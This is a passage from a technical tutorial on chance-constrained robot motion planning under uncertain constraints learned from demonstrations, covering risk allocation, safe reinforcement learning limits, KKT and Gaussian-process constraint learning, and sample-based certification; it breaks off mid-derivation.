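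Physical obstacles usually make the doubts about different cells overlap, as on L. In Chou and colleagues' example of a box with an unknown upper edge, a cell high above the known part is forbidden only if the cells below it are too. A route that climbs through the doubtful region therefore has the violation probability of its lowest cell there, and adding up the cells' probabilities overstates the risk.

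Demonstrations often lead a planner that treats cells as independent to underestimate the probability of a violation. Suppose a passage has three cells, each forbidden with prior probability 0.1, independently of the others. A demonstrator who always takes the best permitted route goes around the passage, although going through it would have been better. At least one of the three cells must then be forbidden. Bayes's rule raises the probability for each cell to $0.1/(1 - 0.9^3) \approx 0.37$, and the cells are no longer independent, since if two are allowed the third must be forbidden. A planner that still treats them as independent calculates a probability of $1 - 0.63^3 \approx 0.75$ that a trip through the passage violates a constraint, but the correct probability is 1.

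The shortcuts also depend on how finely the planner divides the floor. If it splits each of the cells a, b and c into ten strips, a trip along L crosses 30 strips with $q(s) = 0.04$. The sum is then 1.2 and the independence estimate is 0.71, although the robot drives over the same floor and $q(L)$ is still 0.04. As the strips get finer, the independence estimate approaches 1 for every path that touches a doubtful area. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that such approximations can be wrong by many multiples even in simple examples. They instead simulate the robot's motion many times and count the runs that collide.

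Counting also works for an uncertain constraint if the planner has samples of complete constraint sets. The planner checks the whole route against each sample and counts the samples in which the route enters a forbidden cell. If 100 samples match the proportions in the robot's table, the count is 4 for L and 12 for R.

### Several constraints at once

The same reasoning applies when an agent has to obey several rules. Suppose the delivery robot is unsure which cells it may enter and how much noise it may make near the offices. On some route, the probability of breaking the access rule is 0.04 and the probability of breaking the noise rule is 0.03. The probability of breaking at least one rule is between 0.04 and 0.07, and would be 0.069 if the two violations were independent.

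Whether the chance constraint is met at a risk level of 0.05 again depends on how the doubts are related. They could have a common source, for example if the robot doesn't know whether one wing of the building is a recording studio, where both rules would be strict. The robot would then violate the noise rule only when it also violated the access rule, and the total probability of a violation would be 0.04. If a demonstrator's single detour could have been due to either rule, each explanation makes the other less likely, and the total is closer to 0.07.

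Some formulations give each constraint its own risk level, as *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) does for each safe set. With ten constraints at a level of 0.05 each, the probability of violating at least one could be as high as 0.5, which is probably more than the designer intended.

Planners often start instead from one overall risk level and divide it into shares. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this method, called risk allocation. By Boole's inequality, the joint constraint holds if each separate constraint keeps to its share and the shares sum to at most the total. The planner can also divide the risk across time steps, and the shares don't have to be equal. Cordiano and colleagues note that adjusting the shares repeatedly can reduce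 the excess caution. Adjusting them can't help with L, however, because each of the three cells needs a share of at least 0.04, for a total of at least 0.12, which exceeds 0.05.

### Limits on expected totals, single steps and whole runs

Safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error under safety constraints, uses all of these kinds of limit. The survey by Wachi and colleagues sets out how some of them are related. Let $N$ be the number of time steps in a run at which the robot is in a forbidden state, out of $T + 1$ steps in total. For a fixed level $\delta$, the main relations are

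$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(N \ge 1) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(s_t \text{ is forbidden}) \le \delta \text{ for every } t \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[N] \le (T+1)\,\delta.$$

The first step is Boole's inequality. The second holds because being in a forbidden state at time $t$ is one way for a violation to occur during the run. The last step sums the probabilities over all time steps.

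None of the arrows can be reversed in general. Route L satisfies the whole-run limit at $\delta = 0.05$ but breaks the limit on the expected total. Route R satisfies the limit at every step but breaks the one on the whole run. Paternain and colleagues note that their whole-trajectory definition of safety is stricter than an earlier one that considered each time step separately.

The survey states the first implication for limits on the expected cost at each step, but its proof concerns the expected total number of visits to unsafe states. This matters because a limit of $\delta$ on each step separately does not imply the limit on the whole run.

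Wachi and colleagues add that solving a problem with a joint chance constraint directly is quite hard, so most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. Expected totals are much easier to handle. With a constraint posterior, the expected number of forbidden steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(s_t)\Big],$$

which is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process with $q(s)$ as the cost of being in state $s$. Existing algorithms apply without change, and the planner needs only the per-cell map. But the formula also shows why this approach can't separate L from R, as the cost of a step depends on the current cell and not on which cells the robot has already crossed.

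In practice, the limit on the expected total is often tuned to a value well above $\delta$. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can meet such a limit with a violation in every trajectory, as long as the amount stays under the threshold. They consider this unsuitable for tasks like driving, where a single collision is unacceptable.

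Limits on single steps are popular for tasks with no fixed end. Schmid and colleagues explain that, under mild assumptions about the dynamics, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so a whole-run limit can't hold. Cordiano and colleagues show that such a limit can hold if the probability that the first violation happens at step $t$ falls fast enough as $t$ grows, which is possible even when disturbances are unbounded. The risk from doubt about the constraint doesn't accumulate in the same way. If the robot drove up and down route L forever and always moved as commanded, its violation probability would stay at 0.04, while its expected number of forbidden steps would grow without limit.

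Some rules call for a hard limit at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. For an uncertain constraint, a hard limit means setting $\delta = 0$, the most cautious choice, which makes all the conditions in the chain above equivalent.

Per-step checks can still guarantee the safety of a whole run if they all rely on one probability statement that covers all the states together. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) assume that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error margins on an estimate of the safety cost are correct for every state and action at once. Whenever the margins are correct, every action that passes the check is safe, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the run gets longer.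 If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop.

For the delivery robot, the counterpart is a set of cells for which the probability that all are allowed is at least 0.95. The set can include a, b and c, which are all allowed with probability 0.96, but adding d would lower this to 0.92. Any route inside the set meets the whole-run limit, but the designer or the planner has to choose the set in advance, and a set chosen to include d would exclude L.

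### A step cost that guarantees the whole-run limit

A designer who chooses the costs carefully can use methods for expected totals and still get a guarantee about the whole run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to every step in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to every step in a safe one, and requires the policy to keep the expected total cost at or below zero.

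The proof is short. A run with $N$ unsafe steps has $T + 1 - N$ safe ones, so its total charge is

$$N\Big(1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}\Big) - (T + 1 - N)\,\frac{\delta}{T+1} = N - \delta.$$

If the expected total charge is at most zero, then $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. A run with a violation has $N \ge 1$ and a run without one has $N = 0$, so the probability of a violation is at most $\mathbb{E}[N]$. Therefore

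$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta.$$

Paternain and colleagues had proved the same result in a different form, which requires the expected share of safe steps to be at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$.

Mestres and colleagues assume a known safe set, but their proof does not depend on the source of the randomness. If the expectation is also taken over the hypotheses, the expected charge for a step in state $s$ is $q(s) - \delta/(T+1)$, and keeping the expected total at or below zero guarantees $V(\pi) \le \delta$. The total is $0.12 - 0.05 = 0.07$ on both L and R. The method correctly rules out R, but it also rules out L, which meets the whole-run limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

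This construction has the practical advantage of giving a learning algorithm a signal at every step. Mestres and colleagues report that training tended to stall when they used the whole-run constraint directly, possibly because it yields only one yes or no per run. In their experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone, they used a smoothed version of the charge that also encourages the robot to stay away from the edge of the safe set. The smoothed charge is never lower than the original, so the proof still applies.

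They also discounted later steps, meaning that a charge at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as a charge at the start, for some $\gamma < 1$. This worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee, because late violations become cheap. The bound on the violation probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k}.$$

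For a run of 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, this raises a risk level of 0.05 to 0.055. The humanoid made 500 decisions per run (50 per second for ten seconds), and with the same $\gamma$ the bound would be about 1.5, which guarantees nothing. A designer can restore the original guarantee by shrinking the credit for safe steps, which makes the constraint stricter. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, so the experiments are better evidence of the policies' safety than the bound is.

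Chen and colleagues work out how much reward the stricter condition can cost. Let $P^*$ be the best expected reward under the whole-run limit and $\hat P^*$ the best under $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. If the agent can choose any policy whatsoever, then

$$\hat P^* \;\le\; P^* \;\le\; \hat P^* + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The factor $\hat\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the extra reward the agent could gain per unit if the designer relaxed the limit on the share of unsafe steps. When the limit is easy to satisfy, $\hat\lambda$ is small and so is the loss. When safe behaviour requires giving up a lot of reward, the loss can be large, and lowering $\delta$ doesn't necessarily shrink the bound in proportion because $\hat\lambda$ depends on $\delta$.

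The delivery robot could get part of the benefit of L by choosing at random between L and S before each run. If a fall ends the run, the expected number of forbidden steps is 0.12 on L and 0.04 on S. The limit $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 0.05$ then allows L on at most one run in eight, though the whole-run limit allows L on every run.

### Charging only for the first violation

The excess caution comes from counting each unsafe state in a run separately, although together they are one violation under the whole-run limit. Cordiano and colleagues remove it by counting only the first unsafe state. The count is then 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected count is exactly the probability of a violation. The planner only has to add one yes-or-no variable to the state, which records whether a violation has already happened.

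With a constraint posterior, each step contributes the probability that the current state is forbidden and all earlier ones are allowed. On L, a, b and c contribute 0.04, 0 and 0, for a total of 0.04. On R, d, e and f contribute 0.04 each, for a total of 0.12. These totals are the exact values of $q(\tau)$.

Whether this is the right way to count depends on the harm. If the closed-off area on L is a laboratory with a sterile floor, the first entry does all the damage, and crossing b and c afterwards adds none. If a, b and c are three beds of newly planted seedlings, every crossing ruins another bed, so the expected number of violations is the better measure. The expected loss is then 0.12 beds on L, and the same on R if d, e and f are beds too. A designer who cares about both can impose both limits.

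The exact charge also requires more memory than it would with a known constraint. The charge for cell b is 0 only because the robot has already crossed a, and after crossing d it would be 0.04. Because the robot doesn't know whether a violation has happened, a single yes-or-no variable isn't enough, and the planner has to track which hypotheses the route has already violated.

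## Planning when only the constraint is uncertain

If the robot always moves as commanded, each plan produces exactly one trajectory, and the chance constraint $V(\pi) \le \delta$ reduces to $q(\tau) \le \delta$. For the delivery robot, this leaves the choice between L and R, since the only danger on S is a slip. With five hypotheses, the planner can compute $q(\tau)$ by adding up the probabilities of those that a route violates. But if an obstacle's edges could lie anywhere within some range, there are infinitely many hypotheses, and the planner needs a way to compute $q(\tau)$ while it searches for a trajectory.

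Two University of Michigan planners, from 2020 and 2021, use a form of posterior that makes the probability of a violation easy to calculate. A planner can also sample constraints from the posterior and count how often the plan violates them. This works for almost any constraint, but the guarantee then depends on how the planner uses the samples.

### What a locally optimal path reveals

The 2020 planner, by Chou and colleagues, assumes that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as path length, and that each demonstration is *locally optimal*, meaning that no slightly different permitted path has a lower cost. If the cost is path length, the demonstration is like a string pulled tight between start and goal, so wherever it bends, it must be touching an obstacle.

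The *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions, express this mathematically for any smooth cost $c$. Let $g(\tau, \theta)$ be positive when the path enters the region that hypothesis $\theta$ forbids. For a single constraint, the conditions are

$$g(\tau,\theta) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(\tau,\theta) = 0, \qquad \nabla c(\tau) + \lambda \nabla g(\tau,\theta) = 0.$$

The first condition keeps the path out of the forbidden region. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how hard the constraint pushes on the path. The constraint can push the path away from the forbidden region but not pull it in, and $\lambda$ is zero unless the path touches the boundary. The last condition requires this push to cancel the pull toward a path with a lower objective value. The full version has similar terms for the constraints the learner already knows, since a car may also follow a curve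 only because it can't turn more sharply.

The learner knows the path and the cost, and looks for values of $\theta$ and $\lambda$ that satisfy all the conditions. Any $\theta$ for which a suitable $\lambda$ exists is consistent with the demonstration. In the earlier example of a box with an unknown upper edge, the path touches the box only from below, so taller and shorter boxes are equally consistent with it.

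### Finding every consistent constraint

Chou and colleagues describe the unsafe set as a union of boxes. A three-dimensional box is defined by the positions of its six faces, so a hypothesis about one obstacle is a point in a six-dimensional parameter space. They prove that when the unsafe set has this form, the set of consistent hypotheses is also a union of boxes in parameter space. This section uses *block* for a box in parameter space, to distinguish it from a physical obstacle.

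The algorithm searches for the largest block in which every hypothesis satisfies the KKT conditions. The solver can check a whole block at once because a linear inequality holds throughout a block if it holds at the worst corner. The algorithm then removes that block from the search and looks for the largest remaining one, stopping when no consistent hypotheses are left. Chou and colleagues prove that the blocks then cover the whole consistent set, and that for box-shaped obstacles the search ends after finitely many rounds.

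To turn this set into a posterior, they assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every hypothesis that makes it locally optimal and impossible under the others. Bayes's rule then removes the inconsistent hypotheses and rescales the prior on the rest. With a uniform prior, the belief is uniform over the consistent set, and the probability of a block is its share of the total volume. Unlike the noisily rational model, this one has no $\kappa$ to choose, but its likelihood doesn't distinguish between consistent hypotheses.

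Under a uniform belief over parameters, some states are still more likely to be safe than others. Suppose the top edge of an obstacle is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 metres. A point at 1.5 metres is then forbidden with probability 0.75 and one at 2.9 metres with probability 0.05, so a planner with a risk level of 0.05 can cross as low as 2.9 metres. Chou and colleagues also try a prior that gives larger obstacles more weight, and the resulting paths stay farther from the obstacle. Here, a density proportional to the obstacle's height would raise the lowest crossing to about 2.93 metres.

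### Planning against part of the belief

The planner chooses a trajectory and a set of blocks at the same time. The trajectory must be safe under every hypothesis in the chosen blocks. The blocks must not overlap, and together they must contain at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the belief, where $\varepsilon$ is the risk level. The hypotheses outside the blocks then have total probability at most $\varepsilon$, so $q(\tau) \le \varepsilon$. In the delivery robot example, the analogous plan would be L, which is safe under H1, H3, H4 and H5, with a total probability of 0.96.

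Chou and colleagues prove that any solution satisfies the original chance constraint but may not be the best plan that does, because the set of hypotheses under which a trajectory is safe need not be a union of a few blocks. The planner then counts only the part of this set that its blocks cover, so it may reject a trajectory that is safe enough.

For example, a cabinet stands in the corner of a room, and its width and depth are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. A robot is to cross from one wall to the other along a straight diagonal that meets each wall $c$ metres from the corner. A smaller $c$ makes the trip shorter, but the cabinet blocks the path if its width and depth add up to more than $c$. At a risk level of 0.05, the best choice is $c \approx 1.68$. The hypotheses that permit this path fill a unit square with one corner cut off diagonally, and a rectangular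 block of hypotheses cannot follow the diagonal edge.

| Blocks available to the planner | Smallest $c$ it accepts | True probability that the cabinet blocks the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 m | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.78 m | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.70 m | 4.5% |
| exact calculation | 1.68 m | 5.0% |

With one block, the robot takes a longer path than necessary and uses almost none of the allowed risk. More blocks bring it close to the best path, but each one adds variables to an already hard optimisation problem.

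The proof applies to the exact volume condition, which is slow to solve. A faster version replaces the volume of each block with the geometric mean of its side lengths, but Chou and colleagues warn that the chance constraint may then fail. The error can be large. For example, if every parameter's range is scaled to 1, a single seven-dimensional block with sides of 0.95 passes the faster test at a risk level of 0.05 but contains only $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$ of the belief. In practice, Chou and colleagues add the blocks one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, so the final set may not be the best.

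### How the 2020 planner performed

The quadrotor test from the first section had seven unknown parameters, six for an obstacle and one for a limit on control effort due to the uncertain payload. The single demonstration showed that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe, but values above that, up to 100, were possibly unsafe. No plan could satisfy every remaining hypothesis in the 30 time steps allowed, so the planner searched for the smallest achievable $\varepsilon$ instead of meeting a fixed risk level.

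The best first plan lifted the quadrotor over every possible obstacle at the risk of exceeding the control limit. It covered 69.1% of the belief, so its violation probability could be as high as 0.31, far above a typical risk level. The quadrotor updated its belief and replanned after each violation, and the next four plans covered 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the updated beliefs.

These percentages predict how often each number of violations occurs. For example, exactly one violation should occur with probability $0.309 \times 0.549 \approx 0.17$. In an appendix, Chou and colleagues compare the predictions with a histogram of 500,000 simulated runs and find a close match. The percentages imply an average of about 0.53 violations, and the measured average was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

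This is good evidence that the planner computes its probabilities correctly, but the test can't show what happens when the belief is wrong.

Chou and colleagues attribute their block planner's advantage over the sampling planner to its ability to choose which hypotheses to give up. The sampling planner enforced hypotheses in the order it happened to draw them. In one of the runs they illustrate, the block planner had 1 violation, the sampling planner 6 and the optimistic planner 25.

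A second experiment simulated a seven-joint robot arm near a storage rack, with two demonstrations that revealed only part of a shelf. The arm avoided the uncertain region around the shelf but hit a box on the lower shelf that the model didn't include. No single box-shaped obstacle was consistent with both the demonstrations and the contact, so the planner switched to a model with two boxes and found a new path. The whole movement was 8.19 radians long, compared with 18.24 for a planner that used neither the demonstrations nor the box model and 143.31 for an optimistic planner.

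The collision also shows how the bound can fail, since the first belief gave the true arrangement of obstacles a probability of zero. The planner recovered only because the arm could detect contact and survive it. Updating the belief after such a contact took 30 minutes when 300 points on the arm might have touched something.

The maze had 30 unknown parameters, six for each of its five obstacles. The quadrotor could see obstacles within two metres, and the planner ensured that it could brake before entering any region that might be unsafe. A wrong guess therefore led to a detour instead of a collision. An optimistic planner needed an average control effort of 5.51, about four times as much as the first planner, because it explored a likely dead end.

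The maze planner minimised cost divided by the probability of safety, with no fixed risk level. This suits a robot that can stop in time, but it would be a poor substitute for a chance constraint for a robot that can't. If L cost 10 and R cost 8, the ratios would be $10/0.96 \approx 10.4$ and $8/0.88 \approx 9.1$, and the robot would choose R even though R's violation probability is 0.12.

### A probability distribution over functions

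Boxes describe trees and hillsides poorly, and the time needed to fit them grows exponentially with the number of boxes. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021, revised 2022) avoids choosing a shape in advance. It models the constraint as an unknown function $g$ of position, which is positive where a position is forbidden, and uses a *Gaussian process* as the distribution over possible functions.

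In a Gaussian process, the values of the function at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function determines how strongly the values at two points are related, and usually makes the values at nearby points similar. Observing the function at some points changes its mean and uncertainty elsewhere. The uncertainty is small near the observed points and returns to its original level far from them.

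The learner can't observe $g$ directly, but the KKT conditions give two kinds of information about it. At each time step of a demonstration, the learner solves a small optimisation problem to check whether the known constraints alone could explain why the path can't be improved there. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be *tight* at that point, meaning that the path touches its boundary and $g = 0$. The conditions then also give the direction of the gradient of $g$, which points into the forbidden region. They don't give the gradient's size, because a steeper function with a smaller multiplier explains the path equally well.

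The check can miss tight points when the shortest path runs straight along a flat boundary, because the path would be the same without the boundary. The direction can also be ambiguous, typically where a car is braking or turning near the boundary. Chou and colleagues train the Gaussian process only on tight points where the direction is unique. A separate training term makes the process treat the other demonstrated positions as probably safe.

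A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this information fades with distance. Suppose $g$ has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and a squared-exponential covariance with a length scale of 1. A demonstration shows that $g = 0$ at one point and that $g$ falls with slope 1 on the safe side. On that side, the probability that a position is safe is 0.997 at a distance of 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.61 at 2, and it returns to one half far away. A planner that requires a 95% probability of safety would have to stay within about 0.8 of the point.

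### Integrating over the whole path

The planner builds on a *rapidly-exploring random tree*, a standard method that grows a tree of reachable positions from the start by repeatedly extending it toward random points. Before it adds a position, the planner computes the probability that the entire path from the start to that position is safe. If the path has $K$ points $x_1, \dots, x_K$, their values of $g$ have a $K$-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the planner integrates it over the region in which all of them are at most zero:

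$$1 - q(\tau) = \Pr\big(g(x_1) \le 0, \dots, g(x_K) \le 0\big).$$

It adds the new position only if this probability is at least $1 - \delta$. Because the calculation uses the covariances, it accounts for how the uncertainties at different points are related, which separate checks of each state cannot do.

The calculation is exact apart from numerical error, but it covers only the $K$ points. The path could clip an obstacle between two of them, and adding more points can only lower the computed probability that the path is safe. If the points are already close together compared with the length scale, adding more usually makes little difference, because neighbouring values of $g$ are almost the same. Thin obstacles are more of a problem, because a smooth Gaussian process represents them poorly however closely the points are spaced.

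Chou and colleagues tested the method on a cup-shaped region, a car on hilly terrain, a quadrotor near two boxes, a quadrotor near a tree, and an arm with three joints. With a required safety probability of 0.9, planning took between 90 seconds and 3 minutes on average on the car, tree and arm tasks. The five car paths and six tree paths shown were all safe under the true constraint. This is only weak evidence about whether the 0.9 is accurate, since eleven independent plans, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all succeed with probability 0.31.

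The classification errors are more informative. Chou and colleagues counted a state as safe if the mean of $g$ plus a chosen number of standard deviations was at most zero. They measured how many states the method wrongly marked as safe ("false safe") or unsafe ("false unsafe"). The table gives the percentages for the mean alone, for a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, and for an earlier method that fits boxes.

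| Task | Mean only: false safe | Mean only: false unsafe | 2.33 margin: false safe | 2.33 margin: false unsafe | Boxes: false safe | Boxes: false unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 4.684 | 22.616 | 5.284 |
| Car | 1.741 | 0.424 | 0.042 | 66.305 | 5.947 | 0.117 |
| Two boxes | 3.230 | 1.648 | 0.138 | 87.190 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tree | 0.593 | 0.729 | 0.000 | 37.773 | 14.867 | 0.160 |
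| Arm | 1.403 | 0.658 | 0.003 | 73.490 | 17.179 | 0.808 |

A margin of 2.33 standard deviations corresponds to a 99% probability that an individual state is safe. With this margin, the car's false-safe rate falls from 1.741% to 0.042%, but the method wrongly marks 66% of states as unsafe. A margin of one standard deviation already wrongly marks 59%. The planner doesn't use these margins because it checks whole paths, but it also favors familiar areas.

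Chou and colleagues say this caution may be desirable because it keeps the robot away from constraints that no demonstration has touched. They also list it as a limitation, because the Gaussian process needs tight points spread densely over the space, and without them its plans stay close to the training data. This caution would probably make the delivery robot avoid the store room at the far end of the floor.

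In the row for two boxes, the learner was told that the unsafe set was two boxes, and the earlier method recovered it without error. On the tree, where it had to approximate ellipsoids with six boxes, it marked almost 15% of states as safe when they weren't. A designer who knows the shape of the constraint should use it, and the Gaussian process is more useful when the shape is unknown. In both cases, the probabilities depend on the true constraint being a plausible draw from the prior.

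### Later work on optimality conditions

Later papers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) looks for the constraint that minimises how much the demonstrations violate the KKT conditions, which allows for demonstrators who are only roughly optimal. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same model of the demonstrator as the Gaussian process paper and studies active learning, in which the learner chooses which data to collect. That could help with a Gaussian process whose uncertainty is high where there are no demonstrations.

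Zhang and colleagues' method produces a single constraint function, not a distribution. They name three other 2026 papers that recover constraints from the KKT conditions.

### Counting samples from the posterior

When neither blocks nor a Gaussian process suits the constraint, the planner can draw hypotheses from the posterior and count violations. The 2020 planner does this for constraints that its solver can't handle. One of its sampling methods can distinguish L from R because it checks whole paths, looking for the one that violates the fewest sampled hypotheses. Another estimates the probability that each segment is safe and adds a penalty for each risky one. This method treats segments separately, so it gives L and R the same penalty. Chou and colleagues note that neither method guarantees that the plan meets the chance constraint, because the result depends on which hypotheses the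 planner draws.

If a plan is fixed before sampling and has violation probability $q(\tau)$, the probability that none of $N$ independent samples forbids it is $(1 - q(\tau))^N$. A plan with $q(\tau) > 0.01$ therefore passes with probability below $0.99^N$, which first falls below 0.05 at $N = 299$. If 299 samples all permit the plan, we can conclude with 95% confidence that $q(\tau) \le 0.01$. For a limit of 0.05 on $q(\tau)$, 59 samples are enough.

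The 95% refers to the randomness of the sampling and is separate from the risk level. If a fixed plan has a violation probability above 0.01, the test will wrongly accept it at most 5% of the time. The samples also have to be independent. Successive samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo are correlated, so 299 of them provide less evidence than 299 independent samples would.

*CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to plans that some samples forbid. Its planner is for robots that must react in real time, such as an arm that reaches across a conveyor belt while a box moves unpredictably along it. The number of samples that forbid a fixed plan follows a binomial distribution, which determines the largest count that still supports the limit. Accepting any plan that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the samples forbid gives only about 50% confidence that the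 plan meets the limit.

With 100 samples, a limit of 0.05 and 95% confidence, a plan passes the test only if it violates the constraint in at most one sample. Route L has a true violation probability of 0.04, which is within the limit, but it passes only about 9% of the time. With 5,000 samples, the test allows roughly 224 violations, and L, which averages 200, passes about 96% of the time. Certifying a plan whose risk is close to the limit therefore takes far more samples than certifying one that is clearly safe.

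### Why the same samples can't choose and check a plan

The calculation fails if the planner uses the samples to find the plan. Suppose another floor has 1,000 routes to the goal, and each crosses one doubtful cell of its own, which is forbidden with probability 0.02 independently of the rest. Each route's violation probability is then twice the allowed 0.01. The probability that 299 samples all permit a particular route is only $0.98^{299} \approx 0.0024$, so the test almost always rejects a route chosen in advance. But the probability that they all permit at least one of the 1,000 routes is about 0.91. A planner that searches for such a route will usually find one and wrongly claim 95% confidence that its violation probability is at most 0.01.

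The search favours routes that look safer in this particular sample than they are. Brudermüller and colleagues make the same point about their own planner. Their theorem bounds the probability of accepting a given bad plan, but an optimising planner must reject all the bad plans at once, so they call the use of the threshold inside the optimisation a heuristic.

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples after choosing the plan. The plan is then independent of the new samples, so the original calculation applies. But if the plan fails, the planner may try another, and every attempt is another chance to accept a bad plan. With ten attempts at 95% confidence each, the probability of accepting at least one bad plan could be as high as 40%. Requiring 99.5% confidence on each attempt keeps this probability below 5% but raises the number of samples per attempt from 299 to 528. Brudermüller and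 colleagues recommend limiting the number of attempts when time is short and having a fallback controller ready.

If the planner chooses from a finite list of routes, it can also draw enough samples in advance to cover the whole list. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any route with more than a 1% chance of violation passes all $N$ samples is at most the number of routes times $0.99^N$. For 1,000 routes, 986 samples bring this bound below 5%. A 10-by-10 block of cells has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, and 1,372 samples are enough for all of them. Because the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of routes, the planner can use one large set both to choose a route and to certify it. This method doesn't apply directly to a robot that moves through continuous space, because it has infinitely many routes.

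### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* provides a guarantee for a plan optimised against the samples themselves. The planner finds the best plan that satisfies all $N$ sampled hypotheses, then counts the samples in a *support list*, a minimal set that would have led to the same plan on its own. If two samples out of 299 were enough, the plan is not closely fitted to the particular draw and should do well on new hypotheses. If 100 were needed, the plan may be overfitted to the samples.

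Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, set out the current form of this bound. If $k$ is the size of the smallest support list, the violation probability is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \beta$, whatever the distribution of the samples. An equivalent form of their equation for $\epsilon$ is

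$$\Pr(X = k) = \frac{\beta}{N\epsilon}\,\Pr(X > k),$$

where $X$ has a binomial distribution with $N$ trials and probability $\epsilon$. Solving it for 299 samples and 95% confidence gives these limits.

| Samples in the smallest support list | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.9% |
| 6 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 7.1% |

In the example with 1,000 routes, suppose the planner takes the shortest route that all the samples permit. It typically has to reject hundreds of shorter routes first, and ruling them all out takes dozens of samples. The bound is then above 10%, much higher than the true 2%, but unlike the naive count, it doesn't certify the plan at 1%.

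The size of the support list can be bounded in advance for *convex* problems, in which any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) explains that the number of support samples is then at most the number of decision variables, so a designer can calculate how many samples to draw. Avoiding an obstacle isn't a convex problem, because a path to the left of a pillar and a path to the right may both be safe while their average goes through it.

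*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) notes that people long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems, partly because there may be no useful limit on the number of support samples and finding the best plan may be intractable. A more general theory now allows a bound to be computed after the planner has found its solution. Gallo and colleagues point out that this can still be slow, since the planner may have to remove samples one by one and re-solve the whole problem each time. For convex problems, the software toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) automates the calculation. It also handles solutions that violate some of the samples, and counts every violated sample as part of the support list.

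Requiring a plan to satisfy every sample can be very restrictive. Route L satisfies all 59 samples only about 9% of the time, although its violation probability is below 0.05. When the samples together block every path, as happened in the quadrotor test, the problem has no solution.

Gallo and colleagues show that the difficulty with non-convex problems disappears for one useful type of constraint, where the unknown quantity is only a limit on something the plan determines, such as the load on a shelf. However complicated the robot's choices are, only the sample with the lowest limit matters, so the support list has at most one member. The bound also holds for any plan that satisfies the samples, even if it isn't the best one.

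The cabinet in the corner can be treated the same way if the planner requires each point of the path to be beyond the widest sampled cabinet or beyond the deepest one. At most two samples then determine the region to avoid, and 299 samples guarantee a violation probability of at most 2.9% with 95% confidence. As with a single block of hypotheses, the drawback is that the robot has to go around a cabinet as wide as the widest sample and as deep as the deepest, even if no sampled cabinet is both.

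## Combining doubt about the constraint with random dynamics

Routes L and S both have a violation probability of 0.04, on L because the robot may be wrong about the closed-off area and on S because it may slip. Most real routes carry both risks, and the joint violation probability $V(\pi)$ combines them into one number.

### Averaging over hypotheses or over trajectories

Let $\mathbf{1}[\tau, \theta]$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ enters the unsafe set $U(\theta)$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a fixed hypothesis, the conditional violation probability is the total probability of the trajectories that enter $U(\theta)$:

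$$p(\pi,\theta) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \pi, \theta)\, \mathbf{1}[\tau, \theta].$$

The law of total probability then gives $V(\pi)$ as the posterior average of this quantity,

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D) \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \pi, \theta)\, \mathbf{1}[\tau, \theta].$$

This needs no further assumption. Now suppose each trajectory has the same probability $p(\tau)$ whichever hypothesis is true. We can then swap the order of the sums:

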